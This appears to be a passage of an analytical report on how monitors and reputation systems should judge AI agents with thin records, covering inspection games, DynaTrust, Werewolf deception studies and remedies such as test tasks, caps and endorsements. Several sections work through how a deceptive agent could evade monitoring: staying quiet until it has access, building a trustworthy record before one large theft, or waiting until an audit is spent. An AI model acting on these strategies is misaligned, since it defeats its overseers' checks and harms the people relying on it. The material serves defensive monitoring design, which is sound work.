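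A higher score for a quiet agent wouldn't prove that the monitor is biased, because silence may be evidence of deception. The researchers would also need logs from deceptive agents doing similar work, to measure how often each group is quiet. In the example with 1,000 agents, the correct probability that a quiet agent is deceptive is 2.9%. A monitor that gives 20% is using a likelihood ratio of about 25 instead of 3, while one that gives 1% is ignoring silence. The researchers would have to measure the ratio again if deceptive agents learned that the monitor was watching for silence and began to talk more.

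## Would a deceptive agent stay quiet?

A deceptive agent has two main options. It can work rarely and say little until it has an opportunity to do harm, which leaves a monitor with too little evidence to judge it. Or it can build a good record through honest work and do harm later, giving the monitor plenty of misleading evidence. How much a monitor can learn from an agent's silence depends on which option deceptive agents choose, and they may choose differently once they know how the monitor works.

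### What a quiet deceiver gives up

A deceptive agent on an open marketplace can steal less if it stays quiet. Suppose newcomers can get only $10 trial jobs, while agents with a Beta score of at least 0.9 can get $5,000 ones. An agent that steals from its first job takes $10, but if it completes eight trial jobs honestly, it gets paid for those and can steal $5,000 on the ninth. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, too, an agent with a thin record attracts little business and so has little to steal.

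An agent that builds a record gives the monitor more to look at. Suppose each job has a 0.1% chance of revealing what the agent is planning, perhaps because its written reasoning mentions the plan. The chance of exposure is 0.8% over eight jobs and 63% over 1,000. A deceptive agent therefore has a reason to act on its plan soon after gaining access, but not much reason to avoid building a record.

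There is some evidence that talking gives deceivers away. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 language models. Five other models tried to guess a speaker's side from a single statement and were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A measure based on word counts ranked a randomly chosen werewolf above a randomly chosen villager 56% of the time after one turn and 64% of the time after three. The improvement may not come from the extra talk, because some players didn't survive long enough to speak three times. The clearest difference in wording came almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"), so it may not carry over to other settings.

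Deception over a long task can leave a trail too. *LH-Deception* (2025) tested 11 models on long series of connected tasks, supervised by another AI agent. Deception often developed as a chain of escalating acts that was detectable only over the whole series, and sustained misrepresentation lowered the supervisor's trust. An agent that does only two tasks a year doesn't produce a chain like this.

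### When staying quiet pays

A deceptive agent has little to lose by staying quiet if it doesn't need to build up a record to get access. In a company, an administrator usually grants permissions according to the agent's job. A payroll agent that works one afternoon a year can then reach every employee's bank details, and being more active wouldn't give it more access. The main risk of staying quiet in this setting is that the company may disable the account for inactivity.

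A deceptive agent also benefits from staying quiet when one rare action matters a great deal. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of catching any theft, large or small, and bans any agent it catches. An agent that steals $100 at a time gets away with 19 thefts on average before it is caught, for a total of $1,900. A single theft has a higher expected value than that if it is worth more than $2,000.

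If the monitor improves and catches half of all thefts, the repeat thief gets away with one theft on average, worth $100. A single theft, which now succeeds half the time, needs to be worth only $200 to match that. Better detection makes both strategies less profitable, but it hurts the repeat thief far more. So a company that gets good at catching small, frequent abuses should expect a larger share of the remaining harm to come from rare, serious ones.

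### Inspecting 100 of 1,000 agents

Suppose 200 of 1,000 agents are quiet, the other 800 are active, and a monitor has time to inspect 100. Inspecting both groups at the same rate would cover 10% of each, while inspecting only quiet agents would cover half of them and none of the active ones.

Suppose also that ten agents are deceptive, six of them quiet. Spreading inspections evenly across all agents finds one deceiver on average, while inspecting only quiet agents finds three. But if the quiet deceivers learn of this policy and become active, inspectors will check only honest agents. Spreading inspections evenly would still find one of the ten on average, whether they were quiet or active.

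The best split depends on how much harm each kind of deceiver can do. Let *x* be the share of quiet agents that the monitor inspects and *y* the share of active ones, and assume that an inspection always stops a deceiver before it does harm. If a quiet deceiver could do harm worth *Q* and an active one harm worth *A*, the expected harm is

(1 − *x*) × *Q* for a quiet deceiver
(1 − *y*) × *A* for an active deceiver

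where 200*x* + 800*y* = 100. A deceiver that knows the policy picks whichever is larger. The monitor should therefore move inspections from one group to the other until the two are equal, or until one group has all of them. The table sets *A* at 10.

| Harm a quiet deceiver could do (*Q*) | Inspections of quiet agents | Inspections of active agents | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 8.75 |
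| 9 | 4 | 96 | 8.80 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 9.00 |
| 15 | 71 | 29 | 9.64 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

Inspecting quiet and active agents at the same rate is best only when deceptive agents of both kinds can do equal harm. If a quiet deceiver can do less than 87.5% as much harm as an active one, the monitor shouldn't inspect quiet agents at all. If it can do at least twice as much, the monitor should inspect only quiet agents. The under-87.5% case is realistic for a marketplace that gives newcomers small jobs, and the at-least-double case is realistic for a company whose quietest agents have the most powerful permissions.

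The assumption that inspections always work is too optimistic for quiet agents. If a deceptive agent is still waiting for its opportunity, an inspector who reads its log will find nothing wrong, because the agent hasn't acted yet. Suppose inspections stop only 20% of the quiet deceivers they reach, and *Q* is 15. Even if all 100 inspections go to quiet agents, the expected harm is 13.5. Cutting the agents' permissions so that *Q* falls to 9 would reduce the expected harm more than any number of these inspections.

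### Standard inspection games

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the study of problems like this to the 1960s, when game theorists wanted to know how to verify arms control treaties. In the basic version, one party chooses whether to break a rule while an inspector chooses whether to check. If the inspector always checks, the other party obeys the rule and the checks waste money, but if the inspector never checks, the other party breaks it. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so both randomise.

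Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give the solution. Let *l* be the gain from an undetected violation, *f* the fine, *c* the cost of an inspection, and *λ* the probability that an inspection detects a violation. As long as inspections are worth their cost and the expected fine is large enough to deter, the two sides settle at

probability of violation = *c* / (*λ*(*l* + *f*))
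probability of inspection = *l* / (*λ*(*l* + *f*))

Suppose *f* is 40, *c* is 2 and *λ* is 0.8. An agent that could gain 1 needs inspecting 3% of the time, one that could gain 10 needs it 25% of the time, and one that could gain 40 needs it 62.5% of the time. The length of the agent's record doesn't appear in either formula, so it matters only if it affects what the agent can reach or how likely an inspection is to find something.

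Kolokoltsov and colleagues also describe a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour on how thoroughly to inspect two parties. If an inspector finds most of the problems in the first hours of work, the inspector should divide the time between both parties. If only a thorough audit finds anything, the inspector should pick one party at random and spend all the time on it.

A patient agent can also wait until the inspector has run out of inspections. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analysed an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. The other party sees each inspection and can count how many are left. Suppose a company can audit an agent once in 12 months, and the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from an undetected one. The company's best plan is to audit with probability 1/13 in the first month, 1/12 in the second if the audit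 is still unused, and so on up to 1/3 in the eleventh. If the audit is still unused in the last month, the company carries it out then.

If the company commits to this plan, the agent's best response is to behave until the audit has happened and then do harm. The audit comes before the last month 85% of the time, which leaves the agent at least one safe month. The agent gets a safe month 55% of the time with three audits a year and 18% of the time with six. The plan doesn't require the company to know whether the agent has already done harm, which is useful when there are few records.

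Software is in some ways easier to inspect than a weapons site. A monitor can read an agent's logs without the agent knowing, so the agent can't count the inspections. The monitor may also find a violation in the logs months later, whereas the inspector in von Stengel's model can detect one only while it is happening.

### Deceivers that can't react

Some deceptive agents can't choose how active to be, because their owner gave them a job with little work. Others may not know the inspection policy. In either case, the monitor can use silence as evidence without the risk that deceivers will adapt, though it should give silence less weight than one might expect.

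Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* considers random screening at places such as airports, where the same person may be screened many times. Screening people in proportion to how likely they are to be guilty takes as many checks on average as ignoring those likelihoods, because it keeps rechecking the same innocent people. The best rule is to screen in proportion to the square root of the likelihood, so someone nine times as likely to be guilty should face three times as many checks.

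Suppose one of the 1,000 agents is a deceiver, with a 60% chance of being among the 200 quiet ones. Each quiet agent is then six times as likely to be the deceiver as each active one, so the monitor should inspect it about 2.4 times as often, and 38 of every 100 inspections go to quiet agents. On average, the monitor needs 832 inspections to find the deceiver, compared with 1,000 under either proportional or random screening.

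A monitor that keeps a list can do much better by inspecting each quiet agent once and then each active one. It finds the deceiver after about 300 inspections on average, or 500 if it goes through all the agents in random order. But an agent that passes inspection in March may turn harmful in June, so the monitor can't cross that agent off the list permanently.

### DynaTrust and agents that earn trust first

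*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that behave well for a while and then attack. A small language model screens each instruction that one agent on a team sends another, and lets clearly harmless ones through. For the rest, the system picks a jury of agents with relevant roles and enough trust. It weights each juror's vote by the juror's trust multiplied by its stated confidence.

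The verdict then updates the sender's trust score, which is the Beta mean but starts at 1.0 instead of 0.5. A safe instruction adds *w* to *α*, and an unsafe one adds *w* × *Ψ* to *β*. The weight *w* is larger for critical tasks, and *Ψ* is much greater than 1, so one unsafe instruction outweighs many safe ones. When an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts its links to the other agents and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but none of its memory.

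Trust starts at the maximum, so good behaviour can't raise it, but it does make trust harder to lose. Suppose *Ψ* is 10, *w* is 1, and an agent starts with *α* at 1 and *β* at 0. If a newcomer's first act is unsafe, its trust drops to 1/11, or 0.09, and the system isolates it immediately. If an agent has already performed 80 safe acts, its trust drops only to 81/91, or 0.89. The system therefore isolates a deceiver that attacks at once, but one that first builds a long record of safe acts can attack and keep most of its trust. A single false alarm would also remove an honest newcomer from the team.

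Only audited interactions change an agent's trust score, so an agent that does nothing stays at 1.0 indefinitely. If its role fits the task, it could also serve on a jury, where its vote would count for more than that of an equally confident honest agent with one recorded false alarm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on most jurors being honest.

The DynaTrust tests used teams of coding agents, run with four different frameworks and five language models. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, in a ratio of five to one. Some of the agents behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then sent the others harmful instructions or code.

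| Defence | Attacks stopped | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolate an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

These figures exclude the roughly 7% of attacks that the models refused without any defence. AgentShield, an earlier system that judges each interaction separately, stopped 48.7%. The difference is 43.7 percentage points, although the paper's abstract reports an improvement of 41.7%.

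The researchers also ran DynaTrust without its trust history. It stopped 80% of attacks and flagged 6.6% of harmless tasks, averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model. An agent making its first move has no history either, so these figures may be a better guide to how DynaTrust would handle a quiet deceiver. They are still only a rough guide because every attacker tested was a regular team member with plenty of work.

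In a longer trial, one hostile agent mixed 20 attacks with ordinary work over 100 turns. Its trust score fell sharply after attacks such as those at turns 7 and 34, then partly recovered when it returned to normal work. DynaTrust removed it only at turn 69, when its score reached 0.226. The screening could still block individual instructions before then, so the earlier attacks didn't necessarily all succeed. But an agent that needed only one attack would have finished long before its score led to its removal, and the screening would have been the only protection.

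### Do AI agents choose to stay quiet?

Most experiments on deception by language models give the models no real chance to stay mostly inactive. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors kill other players and try to avoid suspicion in meetings. Of the statements they classified as deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive, 2.2% were false, and 0.7% concealed relevant facts.

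The last figure is weak evidence that models rarely deceive by holding back, because speaking was the only action available in meetings and an impostor couldn't choose silence. All the players also ran on Llama 3.2, a fairly old model. Evasive statements were more common in games where players voted more people out (a correlation of 0.56), perhaps partly because longer games have more of both.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) studies behavior closer to the second strategy. In each of ten consecutive rounds, agents made a private plan, announced what they would do, and then acted, so the researchers could tell when an agent had planned to break its promise. But every agent had to announce something, and none could sit out the early rounds and act only in the last.

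Language models can at least consider staying quiet. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), a model playing a werewolf listed silence as one of its options, reasoning that it would make the others suspect each other. For this option, it drafted a polite message that it would like to observe for now. The researchers also told some werewolves to be a "quiet follower", but this doesn't show that a model would choose that style itself. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) lets a Werewolf agent decide whether to speak, and presents this as a departure from earlier agents.

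Saying little in a discussion is also different from working rarely for months. There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI agent had a hidden harmful goal and could decide how much to do while a monitor watched. The fear that deceptive agents will stay quiet therefore rests on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning is fairly convincing for agents that have powerful permissions from the start, but weak for agents that must earn access. The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, because a successful quiet deceiver would be hard to find.

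An experiment could test the reasoning by giving all agents the same hidden goal and the same freedom to stay idle, but giving some full access at the start and making others earn it. If the incentives work as described, agents with full access should stay quiet more often. Researchers could then tell the agents that the monitor will inspect quiet agents first, and see whether they become more active.

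Companies could also report how many interactions each harmful agent had on file when it first did harm. If most had fewer than ten, deceptive agents that stay quiet would be a serious practical problem, but if most had hundreds, monitors should worry more about agents that do harm after building a good record. Either result should be compared with the records of honest agents in similar jobs, since many of those agents also have fewer than ten interactions.

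## What can a monitor do about an agent it knows little about?

A monitor can't tell from two interactions whether an agent is honest, specialised or waiting for an opportunity. It can try to learn more about the agent, or it can limit the agent's actions and check its work so that its record matters less. Each remedy burdens honest agents that rarely interact, and dishonest agents can abuse most of them.

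### Answering "unknown"

The easiest remedy is to show the evidence count next to the score and allow the system to label an agent "unknown". Suppose a marketplace calls an agent good if there is at least a 95% chance that its success rate is above 90%, bad if there is at least a 95% chance that the rate is below 50%, and unknown otherwise. Under the Beta model, an agent with no failures needs 28 successes to be called good, and an agent with no successes needs four failures to be called bad.

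Labelling an agent "unknown" is more accurate than giving it a score of 0.5, but it doesn't help the agent get work. A customs specialist with two jobs a year would stay unknown for fourteen years. An unknown agent is treated as bad if customers see only agents marked "good", and as good if an alarm responds only to "bad". The operator therefore has to attach a separate action to "unknown", such as a test or a spending limit.

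No experiment seems to have measured whether customers treat an agent marked unknown better than one with a low score. Resnick and colleagues suspected that most buyers in their eBay experiment looked only at the overall score, so an evidence count that customers have to click to see may make no difference.

Cheats can inflate a review count with fake reviews. Counting distinct paying customers makes this harder, but an honest agent that has done 100 jobs for one customer then has a count of one. Showing both the number of jobs and the number of customers would let the next customer decide how much weight to give the 100 jobs.

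### Test tasks

Test tasks can build up evidence quickly, as with the 28 sample forms for the customs agent. When a dormant agent returns, an operator that kept the agent's earlier test results can also rerun the same tasks. An agent that now fails tasks it used to pass has probably changed, so its old record is a poor guide to its current behavior.

An owner can cheat by using an expensive model for the test and a cheap one for the work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) also warns that agents can learn to pass well-known tests without being competent, and recommends generating new ones. A platform could mix a few tasks with known answers into ordinary work, so that the agent can't easily tell which jobs are tests. This wouldn't catch an agent that does every task well while it waits for a chance to steal.

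### Trial jobs and Thompson sampling

Real jobs give better evidence about an agent than tests do, but customers are harmed when it fails. A customer can exploit existing knowledge by hiring the best agent they know of, or explore by trying another.

Suppose a customer's usual agent succeeds 97% of the time, and the customer estimates a newcomer's success rate at 50%. Giving the newcomer one job would lower the expected number of successes by 0.47. If the newcomer's true success rate were 99%, switching would gain 0.02 successes per job, so the customer would need about 24 more jobs to make up for that trial. A customer with only five jobs left should stay with the usual agent, while a platform that handles a million has much more to gain from trying newcomers.

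Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, balances the two automatically. For each agent, the system draws a random success rate from the agent's Beta distribution, then gives the job to the agent with the highest draw. After the job, it updates that agent's distribution and repeats the process for the next one. Draws for an agent with a long record are nearly the same every time, while a newcomer's vary widely, so the newcomer occasionally gets the job.

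The table shows how often a newcomer would win against one established agent with 970 successes in 1,000 jobs.

| Newcomer's record | Chance of getting the next job |
|---|---|
| No jobs | 3.1% |
| 1 success | 6.1% |
| 3 successes | 12% |
| 8 successes | 25% |
| 1 failure | 0.1% |

If the system always chose the agent with the highest mean, the newcomer would never get a job. With Thompson sampling, the newcomer waits for about 32 jobs on average before getting one. Against an established agent that succeeds only 80% of the time, the newcomer would get about one job in five, which is sensible because the customer has less to lose by trying it.

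An early failure greatly delays an agent's next job. An honest agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 5% chance of failing its first job, and it would then wait through roughly 1,000 jobs before getting another. A prior closer to the real average for newcomers would shorten the wait, because one failure would then count for less.

Thompson sampling also rewards anyone who registers many identities. With 100 newcomers instead of one, there is a 95% chance that at least one draws a higher value than the established agent. A cheat who owned all 100 would get nearly all the work until those identities began to fail.

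Reserving a fixed share of work for unknown agents limits this, as in the 10% rule that Kamvar and colleagues used for file sharing. Suppose a marketplace reserves 50 of every 1,000 jobs, enough for six newcomers to do eight jobs each. If newcomers succeed 80% of the time and established agents 97%, the reserve causes 8.5 extra failures. The marketplace could refund all ten failed trial jobs, which at $10 each would add ten cents to the cost of every job. The marketplace should pay because a public record benefits all its customers. But it should choose newcomers by verified owner where it can, or a cheat with 100 identities will get most of the reserve.

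A system can also share out work because trusted agents have limited capacity. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) drops the common assumption that a trusted agent can handle unlimited requests. In simulations, methods that accounted for limited capacity produced better overall results than existing ones. But they were designed to use trusted agents' capacity efficiently, so they don't necessarily give an unknown agent its first job.

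A reserve does little for the customs specialist. If customers import live reptiles twice a year, 5% of those jobs is one job every ten years.

### Judging an agent by others like it

A customer that has never dealt with an agent may still have dealt with similar ones. In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) develop an approach they first proposed in 2010. Their agents learn which visible features of past partners went with good or bad behaviour, then use those features to judge strangers. In subjective logic, this prediction can serve as the base rate. Like a peer-group baseline, it then matters less as the stranger builds its own record.

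Suppose bookkeeping agents built on one model family have succeeded 90% of the time, and those built on another 40%. If a monitor uses these base rates as its starting estimates and sets an access threshold of 0.9, a new agent from the better family qualifies immediately. One from the weaker family needs ten successes in a row, compared with eight under a neutral prior. This is right on average, but an excellent agent from the weaker family has to do ten jobs to get the access that a poor agent from the better family gets on its first day.

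The stereotype can also become impossible to correct. If customers stop hiring agents from the weaker family, they won't find out when its developer releases a better version. They need to hire some of these agents occasionally to keep the group's record current.

An agent's model family helps predict its skill, but is much less useful for predicting its owner's intentions, since a fraudster can use the same model as everyone else. A fraudster can also falsely claim to use a trusted model, so a monitor should rely only on features it can verify. Judging agents by their maker is particularly hard on small developers, because a new company has no earlier agents whose records could help a monitor assess its first one. The customs specialist may have no similar agents to be compared with.

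Some stereotypes directly penalise agents that rarely interact. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011), which proposes another model of this kind, gives the example of trusting an agent once it has performed a task more than 100 times. The customs specialist, who does two jobs a year, would need more than 50 years to meet that threshold.

Burnett and colleagues also let agents share their stereotypes, which helps an agent that is new to the network and has no experience of its own. But ten agents may repeat one agent's bad experience, and a listener may count it as ten separate experiences. Burnett and colleagues argue that stereotyping can also help agents detect bias in the opinions they receive, but a listener needs some evidence of its own to compare with those opinions.

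### Endorsements from other agents

An established agent can vouch for a new one. RepuLink, a reputation system that Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, propose for open networks, combines endorsements with ratings from past interactions. A newcomer *j* starts with the reputation

*R*ⱼ = (1 − *α*) Σᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ *R*ᵢ

where *R*ᵢ is the reputation of endorser *i*, *E*ᵢⱼ is the share of *i*'s endorsements that goes to *j*, and *α* is the weight on interactions as opposed to endorsements. The system then rescales all reputations so that they add up to one.

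In a network of 100 agents, the average reputation is 0.01. If *α* is 0.5 and an endorser with a reputation of 0.02 backs four agents equally, each gets 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.0025 from that endorser, a quarter of the average. Ten such endorsers would give a newcomer 2.5 times the average before rescaling. A newcomer with no endorsers gets zero, as in EigenTrust.

Wu and Konstantinidis tested the starting score on three newcomers in a network from Epinions, a consumer review site. Each newcomer had 50 endorsers. The one backed mainly by members with high reputations started high, the one with average backers started in the middle, and the one with weak backers started low. This confirms that the formula works as intended, but the test didn't track the newcomers' later behavior, so it can't show whether the scores were right.

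Endorsements seem less informative than interactions. When Wu and Konstantinidis raised *α* from 0.1 to 0.9, the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 on one network of Bitcoin traders and from 0.79 to 0.85 on another. These figures don't show that endorsed agents behave well, because the researchers used ratings and endorsement counts to decide which traders deserved high reputations.

### Penalties for bad endorsements

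RepuLink penalises agents that vouch for bad ones and rewards those that vouch for good ones. If an agent gets complaints, its endorsers lose reputation, their own endorsers lose a smaller amount, and so on up the chain. In a simulation with seven agents, two endorsers performed equally well, each with 60% of its interactions rated positively. After 30 rounds, the endorser of a good agent had a displayed reputation of about 0.87, while the endorser of a bad agent had about 0.60. The display compresses the values using square roots, so the underlying reputations probably differed by about a factor of two.

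Penalties make endorsements more credible, but they also give a careful agent a reason not to vouch for a stranger. The rewards add to the problem because they depend on the total positive feedback *P* that the endorsed agent has received. An endorser's reward is proportional to

1 − *e*^(−*λP*)

for some constant *λ*. Suppose *λ* is 0.01 and a perfect job earns 10 points of feedback. Two perfect jobs give 0.18, while 100 give almost exactly 1. Vouching for the customs specialist therefore earns less than a fifth of the reward for vouching for a busy agent, though both have done everything right.

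The system also automatically shifts endorsements towards busy agents. In each round, it multiplies an endorsement by 2 − *e*^(−*λP*) and by a factor that falls with complaints, then rescales the endorser's total. If an endorser backs the specialist and the busy agent equally, the specialist's share falls from 50% to 37% after one round, and to about 0.5% after ten if the specialist gets no other job. An operator can avoid this by letting endorsers adjust their endorsements by hand, which Wu and Konstantinidis allow.

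When an agent leaves the network, RepuLink keeps the agent's past ratings but cancels every endorsement it gave or received. If an operator treats a long silence as leaving, an honest but dormant agent would have to find new endorsers when it came back.

Endorsements can also be faked. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes Sybil identities that vouch for one another. It recommends tying each identity to a verified owner, so that the system can disregard endorsements that all come from the same party.

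RepuLink offers some protection, because identities without reputation have none to pass on, and an endorser that backs 100 fakes must split its support among them. But two accomplices that rate and endorse only each other would keep all the reputation that reached them. AgentRank-UC prevents this with random jumps, which RepuLink lacks. Complaints could still lower the pair's reputation, but Wu and Konstantinidis leave resistance to attack for future work.

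Even without fraud, endorsements don't help an agent that nobody knows. An honest agent that rarely interacts with others usually lacks endorsers for the same reason it lacks ratings.

### Limiting what an unknown agent can do

A monitor needs to know less about an agent that can't do much harm. Reid and colleagues argue that judging unknown agents by their behaviour is unreliable, because the evidence takes many interactions to build up and a hostile agent can easily manipulate it. They advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, and to limit in advance which agents their own may deal with and how much is at stake.

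Suppose a marketplace lets each unknown agent handle at most $50. If 10 of these agents are thieves, they can steal at most $500 in total, however well they hide. But a single thief with 1,000 identities could steal $50,000. The marketplace therefore needs a limit for each verified owner and a combined limit for all agents without one. If the combined limit is $5,000 a day, the thief can steal no more than that, but its identities may leave none of the allowance for honest agents.

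Johnson's protocol for shared knowledge bases, *Deliberative Curation*, limits newcomers by tier:

| Tier | How an agent gets there | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Joins | Contributes on low-stakes topics under extra scrutiny; has the minimum voting weight |
| Established | Enough interactions and a high enough score | Reviews other agents' contributions; has normal voting weight |
| Trusted | A higher score | Challenges accepted contributions and helps to settle disputes |

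Newcomers can build a record without anyone having to trust them first, but a specialist that rarely interacts can still take a long time to advance. If the second tier required 20 interactions, an agent with two a year would need ten years to reach it. Johnson acknowledges that reputation in the protocol depends on activity, so agents with larger computing budgets gain more influence, and knows of no way for a protocol to prevent this.

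Dormant agents keep their tier, because it depends on the interaction count and the mean score, and neither falls while an agent is idle.

Johnson also points out that an attacker can create thousands of newcomers at almost no cost, and that their combined minimum votes could outweigh those of trusted agents. The simulations don't show how well the tiers work, because they used a fixed population of 100 agents and never tested the tiers separately.

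### Confirming actions when there is no evidence

Public services and shops often can't tell that they are dealing with an agent. *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital (Loosemore, 2026), explains that an agent working in its user's browser may look exactly like the user. The briefing recommends checking any evidence an agent has of who runs it and what the user has allowed it to do. It also recommends that, for any action that matters, the service set a spending cap, ask the user for fresh confirmation, issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the action. These last safeguards work even if the software provides no evidence.

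The briefing is stricter about agents that identify themselves as software but can't prove who runs them. Its diagram of the checks has the rule "No signature, no entry". An honest agent from a small developer could therefore get more access by working through its user's browser than by declaring itself, and the service would then know even less about its visitors. A service could avoid this by giving unsigned agents the same capped access as an unverified browser session.

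Asking people to confirm an agent's actions takes up their time. If the payroll agent asked for approval at each of its 400 sign-ins, whoever was responsible would probably stop reading the requests. One summary of all the tax forms would be easier to check. For agreements between companies' agents, Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before a transaction clears. This works for a payment but not for a copied customer file, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

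Inside a company, an administrator can limit when an agent has access as well as what it can reach. The payroll agent could get permission to open bank details on the one afternoon a year it needs them and lose it that evening. It would be a much less attractive target for the rest of the year, and nobody would need to judge whether its inactivity was suspicious.

### Checking the work itself

A customer who can check a job before accepting it has less need to know who did it. Suppose a bad bookkeeping job costs $100, and a $5 check catches 90% of bad jobs before they do harm.

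| Agent | Chance of a bad job | Expected cost without a check | Expected cost with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 20% | $20 | $7 |
| Established | 3% | $3 | $5.30 |

The check is worth paying for if the chance of a bad job is above about 5.6%. It therefore makes sense to check every job from the unknown agent and only occasional jobs from the established one. If the unknown agent has to pay for the checks, it earns $5 less per job at first, but each job that passes adds good evidence to its record.

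Chishti and colleagues designed AgentReputation for markets where agents debug software or look for security flaws. It would record how strictly someone checked each job. Checks would be ranked by how much they reveal and how hard they are to fool, so a review by experts trying to break the software would rank above an automated test. It would also keep a separate record for each type of task.

In an example from AgentReputation, two agents are candidates to audit software that handles $10 million. One has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate according to automated tests, and ten security audits, which only automated scanners checked. The other is newer and has completed just 50 debugging tasks but 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate on the audits according to expert reviewers. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent. AgentReputation ignores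 the debugging and picks the newer one.

This helps specialists, because a few strictly checked jobs can outweigh hundreds of irrelevant ones. It also makes thin records more common. The busier agent, for example, has done 510 tasks, but only ten count towards an audit. Chishti and colleagues haven't settled how much more a strict check should count than a lenient one, and they haven't tested the system.

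They also don't solve the cold-start problem. An agent that has done no jobs has no record to check, and it can't build one until someone hires it. They suggest larger deposits, restricted first tasks and demonstrations, and say that finding the right balance will take experiments.

Checkers can be wrong or dishonest. Chishti and colleagues note that experts disagree, automated tools raise false alarms, and an agent could arrange for a friendly checker to approve its work, so they recommend assigning checkers at random. Weighting checkers by their records may help when there are few of them, but the evidence is slight. Johnson replayed ratings from Community Notes, a system in which users of the social network X judge notes that add context to posts. For notes with 5 to 15 ratings, weighting raters by their records matched the official outcome 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a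 simple majority, a difference of about three notes out of 198. For notes with more than 200 ratings, the simple majority did better.

Checking the finished customs forms also wouldn't reveal whether the agent had copied the importer's files, so customers who check the work still need to limit what the agent can access.

### Which remedies help which agents

The table shows how much each remedy is likely to help an honest agent, depending on why its record is thin. Its entries are judgements based on how the remedies work, since no study seems to have compared them on the same agents.

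| Remedy | New | Dormant | Specialised | Poorly connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "unknown" | Yes, if a test or small job follows | Yes, if old evidence fades | A little; may stay unknown for years | Yes, if the count shows distinct customers |
| Test tasks | Yes | Yes, by repeating old tests | Yes, if realistic tests exist | Yes |
| Reserved trial jobs | Yes | Yes, if open to returning agents | Hardly; too few jobs exist | Yes |
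| Similar agents | Yes, if its group does well | Partly; its software may be out of date | Hardly; few agents are similar | Yes, if its group does well |
| Endorsements | Only if someone vouches for it | Not if they lapse | Partly; quiet agents can lose support | Hardly |
| Limits on actions | Yes, for small jobs | Yes | Partly; limits may last for years | Yes |
| Checking the work | Yes, once hired | Yes | Yes, if a checker knows the field | Yes |

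Test tasks, limits and checks help the widest range of agents because they don't depend on what others have said about an agent. Endorsements depend on this most, so they help least where evidence is scarcest. A marketplace could combine tests, limits and checks by testing the customs specialist on sample forms, giving it one shipment at a time and having a customs officer check the first few. The specialist could then start this week instead of in fourteen years, although a patient, deceptive agent could pass the same steps.

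### Agents that leave little trace on purpose

Some agents have thin records because their users want privacy. Someone whose agent books appointments at an addiction clinic, for example, may well want it. Collecting more information about such agents would help the monitor but reduce their users' privacy.

Legal demands on an agent's records can conflict. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of a paper by a group of UK regulators, lists a need for agents to produce auditable records, but also says that agents should handle data on a need-to-know basis to comply with data protection law. A company could keep the outcome of each job and whether anyone complained, and delete the details of what the user asked for. An investigator would then have less evidence if something went wrong.

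Loosemore similarly argues that services should be able to check a user's instructions to an agent without learning more about the user than necessary. A clinic's booking system needs to check that the agent may book one appointment this month, but it doesn't need a record of what else the agent has done for its user. The user gets a receipt and can challenge a booking they never asked for.

An agent can use cryptography to prove something about its record without revealing the rest. With a zero-knowledge proof, for example, it could show that it has completed at least 28 jobs without naming the customers. Chishti and colleagues warn that such proofs take extra computing power. Another method, differential privacy, hides individual jobs by adding random noise to the published figures, but the noise weakens the evidence.

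Adding noise to success counts distorts short records the most. Suppose a platform adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each agent's count. For an agent with 1,000 jobs, this shifts the success rate by about 0.3 percentage points. For an agent with three jobs, the typical error is about 100 percentage points, so the published rate is useless.

Limits on an agent's actions, such as a $50 transaction cap, protect a shop however little it knows about the agent, so the user can keep their history private as long as they accept small transactions. For larger ones, the agent could use the private one-per-person identifiers that Friedman and Resnick proposed, or leave a deposit. A user who wants large transactions with no record is asking the shop to take the risk, and the shop can reasonably refuse without assuming that the user has something to hide.
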